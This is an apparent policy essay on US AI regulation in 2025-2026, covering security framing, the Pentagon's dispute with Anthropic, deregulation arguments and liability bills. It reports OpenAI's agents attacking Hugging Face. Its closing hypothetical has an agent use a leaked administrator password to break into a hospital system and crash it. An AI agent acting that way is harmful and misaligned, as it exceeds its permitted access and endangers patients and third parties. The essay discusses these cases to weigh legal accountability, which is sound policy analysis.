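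The case for government testing is strongest for nuclear weapons, because much of what a tester needs to know is classified. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, to check its models for nuclear risks. In hacking, private companies employ many of the leading experts. The expertise also doesn't have to be American. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week's *AI*, calls Britain's AI Security Institute the best-funded AI vetting agency in the world and says it was the only government agency that Anthropic trusted with Mythos. Her example suggests that a government can build a good testing body without passing a licensing law, as long as companies cooperate. If a company refuses, the government needs legal authority to test its models. The Week also quotes a proposal for mandatory audits "by independent expert bodies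 overseen by the government", which would provide that authority without requiring officials to run every test.

### Why security might persuade Republicans

Supporters of safeguards also make a political argument. Many Republicans who dislike regulation accept a strong federal role in defence, intelligence and export control. Agencies already do this work, so Congress could give them new tasks instead of creating a large new regulator. Some measures would appeal both to people who fear AI and to people who fear China. For instance, if the government knew where advanced chips were, it would be harder to smuggle them to China, and officials would have a better idea of who could train a dangerous model.

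In Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published soon after the 2024 election, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously, because Democrats tended to attach every other cause to them. Ball later worked on AI in the Trump White House. His main example was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It suggests that companies consult environmental groups and affected communities, among others, about trade-offs involving equity and the planet. Ball believed this approach had turned many Republicans against AI safety, so much that some wanted to close the AI Safety Institute. He thought a Republican administration could instead hire good technical staff to study and test for the worst risks, in partnership with the companies.

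Ball's advice supports much weaker measures than those in Romney's bill. He called catastrophic AI risk "a scientific concern, not a cause for imminent strict regulation", and he was describing an opportunity that Republicans might not take. A Republican could accept all of Ball's advice and still vote against giving officials the power to block a model.

In February 2025, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that innovation, national security and competition were driving the new administration's AI policy. But it also reported that the administration was targeting the AI Safety Institute in its mass firing of probationary employees.

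### Whether calling it security changes anyone's mind

Many advocates responded by talking about "AI security" instead of AI safety. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI politics, thought this would fail. He wrote in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that politicians in 2023 knew little about AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Advocates could shape their first impressions by stressing national security to conservatives and the power of big technology companies to liberals. By 2025, he argued, politicians had views of their own, and many saw AI safety as a kind of Biden-era regulation. If advocates for AI security asked for the same limits as before, politicians would notice, because "people aren't that stupid".

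Leicht says a new name can work only as a signal that the agenda has changed, and that adding export controls and secure data centres to the old list had not been enough. He also argues that Congress often passes bipartisan bills quietly when they carry little political risk and few voters are watching. Strict AI safety rules are politically risky, he says, because opponents can say they slow the economy or help China, so one party always has a reason to turn them into a partisan fight.

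The best reply is that some advocates had already changed their agenda. Romney and his co-sponsors left out the social concerns in Biden's executive order and limited their bill's mandatory tests to weapons and cyber threats. This concession makes the bill easier to defend as a security measure, but we can't tell whether it would have won over other Republicans, because the bill never came to a vote.

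A new name can also help protect an existing institution. When the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* reported that the institute's work did not appear to change dramatically, and attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety". This is still consistent with Leicht's theory, because the institute's tests were voluntary and cheap, so Republicans had little reason to object once the word was gone. They would have more reason to object to a mandatory review that could delay an American model.

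*AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a response to Leicht, favours reframing for another reason. It argues that outsiders think AI safety is about stopping AI from killing everyone, and that few messages are less attractive in politics. That may be true, but the events of 2026 probably changed the politics more than any choice of words did. The White House paid attention to Mythos because of what it could do to computer networks. Leicht had acknowledged that a serious incident might change the politics, but warned advocates not to wait for one because the first accident could be a catastrophe.

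A narrower agenda can miss some risks, however. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* explains that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an enemy, and warns that the change of name may reflect a dangerous narrowing of focus. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* similarly argues that officials who concentrate on hostile states and stolen weights may neglect weaknesses in the models themselves, such as their dependence on huge amounts of training data and their tendency to drift over time. Romney's bill would not have required any test for the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

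It is also unclear how much influence security-minded officials had. In a later post, Leicht described an "atrophied national security community" that had fallen out of favour with the Trump administration. He acknowledged that a House committee on China had revived some hopes for a security-led approach to frontier AI. But he thought proposing bills with little chance of passing was very different from making law. His doubts may have been too strong, since by 2026 two senior Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were in talks about AI legislation with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

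### Whether arms-race reasoning lowers standards

A different objection is that security arguments make AI less safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise it against AI companies and AI safety organisations in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

The argument begins with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped invent modern risk analysis and wanted explicit limits on risk even during an arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks that people accept in daily life. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

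No democratic process has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and safety groups have used their own judgement instead, and have justified it by citing China and speculative existential risks. They say these groups have also changed what safety terms mean. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI developers apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without giving a number or a setting.

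Engineers often rate a protective system by how often it fails when it is needed. The strictest of four common levels allows at most one failure in 10,000 times, and the loosest allows up to one in 10. A safeguard meant to stop a military AI system from firing on civilians would reach only the loosest level if it failed once in 50 times, even if the underlying model did very well on general tests.

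Khlaaf and Myers West fear that the Defense Department will adopt commercial models on the strength of such general tests, which they compare to approving an aircraft without asking what kind of aircraft it is. They cite Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate these models for defence. It looked at general capabilities and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Military standards often influence civilian ones, so lower standards could spread to power stations and other infrastructure. They add that the redefinition made safety easier to mock. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that building things such as reliable power plants would win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not, but reliable power plants depend on safety engineering.

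Supporters of safeguards can reply that pre-release tests serve a different purpose. Romney's proposed office would have assessed whether a model makes it much easier to create a pathogen. The developer may release that model to millions of people who will use it in different ways, so there is no single use to test it for. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that careful tests of capabilities can be useful, but deny that passing them makes a system safe to rely on. Both points can be true. Their description of claims about AI's capabilities as unsubstantiated has held up poorly on hacking, but a model can be excellent at finding software weaknesses and still be unreliable at choosing targets.

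The complaint about missing thresholds is harder to answer, because Romney's bill left officials to decide when a developer had done enough to reduce the risk. Advocates who stress the race with China to win votes may also be helping people who want the military to adopt AI quickly.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Calling something a security problem can also change what a government is allowed to do about it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* draws on work by the political scientists Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde to explain that leaders who persuade others of an urgent threat gain legitimacy for extraordinary measures, and that governments can abuse this. In 2026 the Trump administration used security powers against Anthropic, a developer that had limited how the military could use its models.

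The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contractual terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these restrictions technically or directly see how the department used the model. The department did not regard the restrictions as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

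That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

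Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even non-military business. Hegseth then issued formal designations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. Lin noted that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures she was reviewing. She also noted that Hegseth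 had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that the government was now discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which was reviewing the other designation, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military supply during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

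The courts could disagree because the two laws define the risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority in the Washington case held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, and that the law requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they had no reason to doubt that its intentions were noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, like both judges in the majority a Republican president's nominee, dissented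 because she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The government has a serious argument that a military needs to know that the AI systems it depends on will work. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group, made this argument in response to Lin's ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. It is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian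 business.

The dispute creates a problem for supporters of safeguards, who want developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Under the appeals court's reading, a refusal that the department finds inconvenient can count as manipulation, whatever its purpose. Government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. A law that told developers which safeguards to build would give them some protection, because the government could hardly punish a company for obeying it.

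Officials also depend on developers to say frankly what their models can do. In her March order, Lin noted warnings from outside groups that the government's actions were discouraging open discussion of AI safety (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026)). If companies expect to be punished for talking about risks, a testing agency will learn less from them.

Hegseth's demand and Romney's bill also both assume that elected governments, not companies, should decide how much risk to accept from powerful AI. Romney wanted to use that authority to make companies more careful, while Hegseth used it to make one company less restrictive. Anyone who wants to give security agencies power over frontier models therefore has to consider how a future president might use it. Congress could limit the danger by defining the powers narrowly and requiring the government to give companies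 notice and a chance to respond before it acts. The case is only partial evidence of this danger, since it concerned what the government buys and Congress did not write either procurement law to regulate AI.

Opposition to the designation did not follow party lines. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists court filings supporting Anthropic from Dean Ball, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive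 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case and rules for Anthropic, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, though other federal agencies may still use the model.

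## The argument that national security requires speed

The speed position is that national security requires the United States to develop AI faster than China, with few new rules. President Trump holds this view, and it has guided his administration's AI policy since he returned to office in January 2025. People who hold it can accept that an American model might help someone build a weapon and still think Americans would be in more danger if China had the best models.

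### Why speed might make the country safer

The argument for speed starts with the power AI could give a country. In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), senior Trump advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's AI standards and gain both economically and militarily. A country with much better AI than its enemies could find weaknesses in their networks first, analyse intelligence faster and plan operations better. It might also have to fight less. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, connects this hope with political scientist A.F.K. Organski's argument that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to attack.

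Supporters of speed add that China will not stop. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best. Sacks responded that Biden's executive order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries with different values. Many Democrats share the premise. In his farewell address Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, though he also wanted safeguards.

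American rules also slow American companies first. Complying with a rule takes money and staff and may delay a product, and Congress can't enforce its rules at a Chinese company like DeepSeek as it can at OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance argued that heavy regulation would also unfairly help established companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more revenue than new competitors can.

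State laws can multiply the cost of compliance. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that a patchwork of state laws "risks bogging down innovation", and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. If complying with one state's AI law costs a company $300,000 a year, complying with fifty different laws could cost up to $15 million. A business with $50 billion in revenue would barely notice that expense, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue could not afford it. The actual total would be lower, since a company that meets the strictest state's requirements will often satisfy the others too. Because start-ups rarely build frontier models, the argument works better against state laws that apply to every business using AI than against safety laws for a few large developers.

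The last claim is that the law already punishes harm. Fraud and hacking are illegal whether or not the culprit uses AI, and agencies that oversee medicines or banks can apply their current rules to AI products. This argument is reasonable for ordinary harms, where the threat of punishment deters people and victims can recover their losses. It is much less reassuring for a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

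### What the administration has asked for

The administration set out its policy in a speech and four main documents. Only the executive order has legal force, and it binds federal agencies, not AI companies.

| Statement | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Foreign governments and companies | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal agencies | None of its own; agencies carry it out under powers they already have |
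| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Federal agencies | Binds agencies until a president revokes it; cannot repeal state laws |
| Legislative framework, March 2026 | Congress | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six technology companies | None; voluntary |

At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vance said he would talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (The Washington Times, 2025), and invited other countries to work with American companies. He also accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and military purposes, and warned Europeans against partnerships with them. More than 60 nations signed the summit's statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Supporters of light regulation welcomed the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his vision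 of "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try new things without first asking the government. But Vance did not dismiss safety altogether. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Five months later, the White House turned the speech into instructions in its Action Plan, telling agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI. It wanted the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations reviewed for legal theories that might burden AI companies. Agencies giving out AI money were to consider each state's AI laws and limit funding where those laws might make the money less effective, although the White House added that states should remain free to pass "prudent laws". It also planned faster permits for data centres, more electricity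 and the use of federal land for construction. The law firm McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes these as nonbinding goals.

Besides deregulation, the White House wanted agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias". This condition would apply only to companies that wanted federal contracts. The White House also told the standards body NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance that Dean Ball had blamed for turning Republicans against AI safety.

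Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. He justified the order partly on security grounds, writing that American leadership in AI would promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and he set up a task force under the Attorney General to challenge state laws in court (AlgeriaTech, *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation*). He also threatened to restrict some federal money, including broadband grants, for states that did not comply with his policy (AGORA, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

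The order puts pressure on states, but to block a state law the federal government still has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. A conflict is hard to prove for frontier safety laws because Congress has passed no general statute on the subject. The security argument fits some state laws better than others. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) mentions laws on algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and transparency. Banning deepfakes does little to help China, while requiring a developer to disclose details of a frontier model might slow it down a little.

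Trump's order also told Sacks and Kratsios to write recommendations for Congress, which the White House released on 20 March 2026. They made 27 recommendations in four pages and wanted existing agencies to do the oversight (DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026)). They asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" (Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026)). But the administration accepts that Congress should regulate AI companies for some purposes. The recommendations include privacy protections and age checks for AI services that children are likely to use (Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) expected child safety and worker training to advance more easily than preemption,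 which divides the parties.

### Safety measures in the Action Plan

Supporters of safeguards could find much to like in the Action Plan. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The White House assigned CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for these risks. It reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, dangerous capabilities found in American models are ones that foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI was also to examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses that an adversary could exploit.

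On this reasoning, the government tests American models partly to prepare for Chinese ones, so testing helps the country compete. But the White House wanted CAISI to work "in partnership with" developers. Companies do not have to hand over their models, and CAISI cannot stop a release. Mitt Romney's bill would have let officials do so.

The measures on biology were firmer. The White House wanted to require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It also asked for enforcement, because institutions previously had only to declare that they complied. Screening can stop an attacker no matter which country's model gave the instructions, but a buyer without federal funding could still use a supplier that doesn't screen.

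The White House also acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI in defence. It proposed that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military research, lead a research programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attempts to fool a model. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats to critical infrastructure, plans for responding to AI failures, and data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. These passages mainly concern whether the military can depend on its own AI. The White House did not tell developers what to do if they found they were losing control of a system.

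The plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, works against the rest of it. The White House encouraged these models because it hoped that American ones would become global standards, and it left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". Even if CAISI found that a model gave substantial help with biological weapons, the developer could still legally publish the weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards.

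### Trump's answer to the companies

In 2025 AI companies supplied many of the arguments for speed. OpenAI, for instance, told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for slower development. In posts on 14 September, WLRN reported, Trump called AI takeover a "hoax" and asked why an industry would want rules that could bankrupt it. Around the same time he rejected new guardrails, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (September 2026).

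One answer to Trump's question suits his side: as Vance points out, established companies can benefit from rules that keep out competitors. But executives who ask for limits that would cost them a lot of money may also simply believe the danger is real. Trump's confidence in the president is harder to defend as a long-term policy, because it depends on who holds the office and what power the law gives that person over private companies.

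On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies. It provides for internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) notes that Trump called it "morally binding" although nobody can enforce it in court. AP later wrote that the accord left room for future regulation. An external auditor could find problems that a company had missed or ignored, but the accord gives the government no power to make the company fix them. In December Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that the conduct of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, one of the signatories, showed that technology executives cannot police themselves.

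On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026). Putting an intelligence official in charge suggests that Trump took advanced AI seriously as a security matter even while he mocked the fear of a takeover. A president can use such a body to coordinate agencies, but would need a statute to impose testing or licensing on companies.

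### Abiri's case against deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the speed position is self-defeating. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than any oversight could, so a country should win first and write the rules later. Other critics deny that there is an AI race or want to end it, but Abiri accepts the race for the sake of argument. He says deregulation would make the winning country safer only if its lead lasted, rules caused serious delays, and being first brought more security than hasty development took away.

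Abiri argues that AI advantages disappear within months. On a popular website where users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. But the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

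Abiri gives several reasons why rivals catch up quickly. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability fell by a factor of 280 in two years. Developers publish many of their models, researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and hackers steal secrets. DeepSeek reported spending only about $6 million on a training run, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, and it used chips that the United States had already restricted. Abiri says that a country that gives up safety rules to move faster accepts permanent risks for a lead of only a few months.

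Abiri says that well-designed rules need not slow companies much and can even speed them up. A British financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time to get authorisation by 40%. After Congress reformed American drug review in 1992, the time to review a typical new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Fixed timetables also let companies plan in a way that unpredictable lawsuits and investigations don't. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

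This is the weakest part of Abiri's case. The drug example shows that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but not that regulation is faster than no regulation. Ten months would also be a very long wait for an AI model. Abiri presents a survey about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, as early evidence about AI. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors said clear rules were the main thing that would help a market grow. The cost of Dodd-Frank to small banks supports Vance's claim that regulation protects large companies.

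Abiri considers the effect on security over three periods, taken from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, cheap AI helps attackers spread disinformation and write malicious software. The main defences against disinformation are labels showing where a file came from, disclosure of how platforms promote content, and legal liability, and he says companies have done too little voluntarily. In the medium term, AI could help more people make biological weapons. A company that tests its models carefully loses time to one that doesn't, so competition discourages testing unless the law requires it. In the long term, governments that fear losing the race may deploy systems they can't control. A rival could also erase the leader's advantage at once by stealing its model weights and competing with the same system.

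Abiri calls the result "mutually assured deregulation". Each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other will, and both end up more exposed to accidents, criminals and each other. His discussion of the near term focuses on disinformation, but the attack on Hugging Face makes hacking a better example. OpenAI's agents harmed another American company, and no law required the testing or containment that might have prevented it.

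### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

The benchmark figures are good evidence that Chinese developers copy quickly, but they don't show that an American lead is worthless. When two models score near the top of an old test, the gap between their scores is small even if one is much better at harder work. The figures also end in February 2025, so they don't show how large the gap is now. DeepSeek's $6 million covered one training run, and Abiri acknowledges that total development probably cost much more. A country with ten times the computing power can also run many more copies of a model, which may matter as much in a conflict as having a slightly better one.

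A short lead could be valuable too. Suppose an American company builds a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software six months before China has an equal one. If American utilities and banks repair most of those flaws in that time, the Chinese model will have fewer flaws to exploit when it arrives. Abiri accepts that a temporary lead might justify the sacrifice if it let a country secure its critical infrastructure, but he doubts that racing works this way. The example also only partly supports the case for speed, because the company would have to limit the model's release, giving it to defenders first and keeping it from everyone else.

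The two sides also disagree about how much a rule would delay developers. The 90-day review in Romney's bill could use up about half of a six-month lead in releasing products, but the developer could keep training its next model during the review, so it might lose much less of its lead in research. A rule that stopped training would set research back more. Neither the phrase "few new rules" nor Abiri's general defence of regulation distinguishes between these two kinds of rule.

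Sacks and Abiri are both partly right about China. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments, and Baidu had to delay its chatbot for about six months while officials reviewed it. But before the rules took effect, regulators dropped a plan to license all such services, and companies had registered 346 services by March 2025. The rules also serve political censorship, which does little to prevent a catastrophe. China restrains its companies, but its rules are poor evidence that it would accept limits on how powerful its models become.

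Supporters of speed can best answer Abiri with his own evidence. If Chinese developers can match American models within months and publish the weights, strict American rules would keep dangerous abilities from criminals only for those months. Abiri wants international cooperation to solve this, but he also describes how the United States and China have both avoided binding limits. Both sides of the debate can more easily support measures that protect against misuse of any model, such as DNA screening and more secure computer networks, and the White House included these in the Action Plan.

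Fast copying is just as much of a problem for people who want to race. If China soon gets whatever American companies build, each American breakthrough also helps an adversary gain the same ability sooner. The American lead lasts longer if companies guard their model weights and research secrets well, so supporters of speed have their own reason to want strict security rules for developers. In the Action Plan, however, the White House only told agencies to collaborate with companies on security.

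## The argument for company liability and public accountability

The accountability position is the view that AI laws should hold companies responsible to the public through liability, mandatory rules or bans. Its supporters distrust AI companies more than they fear foreign governments, so they object to the September 2026 accord, which largely leaves the companies to police themselves. The day after the signing, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told a Senate hearing that companies could simply choose to stop being "morally bound", according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

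### What the coalition agrees on

On 15 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, organised the event. Sanders said executives who wanted profits were making decisions for everyone. Bannon said the executives had money and power but not the public's trust. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the two disagreed about what to do next. Sanders hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to stop any exchange of chips or knowledge with China and send home Chinese nationals in American AI laboratories.

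Concern for children has united the two parties most easily. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored the GUARD Act with Connecticut Democrats Blumenthal and Chris Murphy and Alabama Republican Katie Britt. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and set criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026).

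Hawley and Sanders both worry about jobs too, but Sanders would redistribute much more wealth. In June 2026 he proposed a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. National conservatives, who want the government to protect the nation, religion and the family even against big business, have other worries. At their 2025 conference, where Hawley spoke about AI and unemployment, another speaker called superintelligence a false god and argued that it would ruin work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived.

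Sanders and Hawley also differ on whether AI is an existential threat. Sanders says it is, while Hawley told a hearing on 30 September that he did not know. MeriTalk reports that Hawley objected to executives who warn of the end of the world and then avoid blame for the harm their products cause.

Liability works for this coalition because its members don't have to agree on which harm is worst. If a company has to pay for the damage it causes, a parent, a worker and a hospital can each bring their own case. In *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a toy car. Parents can sue the manufacturer if a defective car injures their child, and he asks why AI should be different.

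Hawley made that argument in September 2025 for the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The bill would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue a developer for a defective design or for failing to warn them of a danger. State attorneys general and the US attorney general could also sue. Developers could not use their terms of service to make customers waive these rights, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a separate bill that week to require the government to evaluate advanced models before release.

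### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

That law generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. One clause covers damage that an intruder causes recklessly, by ignoring a known and serious risk. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that this clause could apply to a company that deliberately turns off an AI system's safeguards while leaving it connected to the outside world. But even this clause requires the entry to be intentional. If an agent breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task, its developer and user may have had no idea that it would. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes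 this as the gap the bill is meant to close.

The two senators set different standards of fault for the people who run agents and the companies that build them:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

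Hawley wrote that users would be liable when they deployed agents "in a reckless way". This makes more sense than MeriTalk's report of the terms, which applies the word "recklessly" to the agent, because it is hard to see how a court could judge a program's state of mind. The standard for developers is stricter because a company can have reason to know about a danger without being aware of it, as long as a sensible developer with the same information would have seen the problem.

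Developers could face both criminal charges and civil claims. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop an operator or developer that was committing, attempting or conspiring to commit a hacking offence. Current law lets a victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue a hacker, and victims would presumably use the same route against companies covered by the bill.

### An agent that crashes a hospital

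Suppose a billing company uses an AI agent to collect unpaid insurance claims from a hospital's records system. When the system rejects its login, the agent finds an administrator's password in a public file, uses it to get in, and runs so many searches that the system crashes. The emergency department turns ambulances away for 12 hours, and the hospital spends $2 million on repairs.

Under current law, prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone, because neither the billing company nor the agent's developer meant to enter the system without permission. The hospital has lost far more than $5,000, but it still has to show that someone broke the hacking law. It could instead sue for negligence, arguing that one or both companies failed to take reasonable care.

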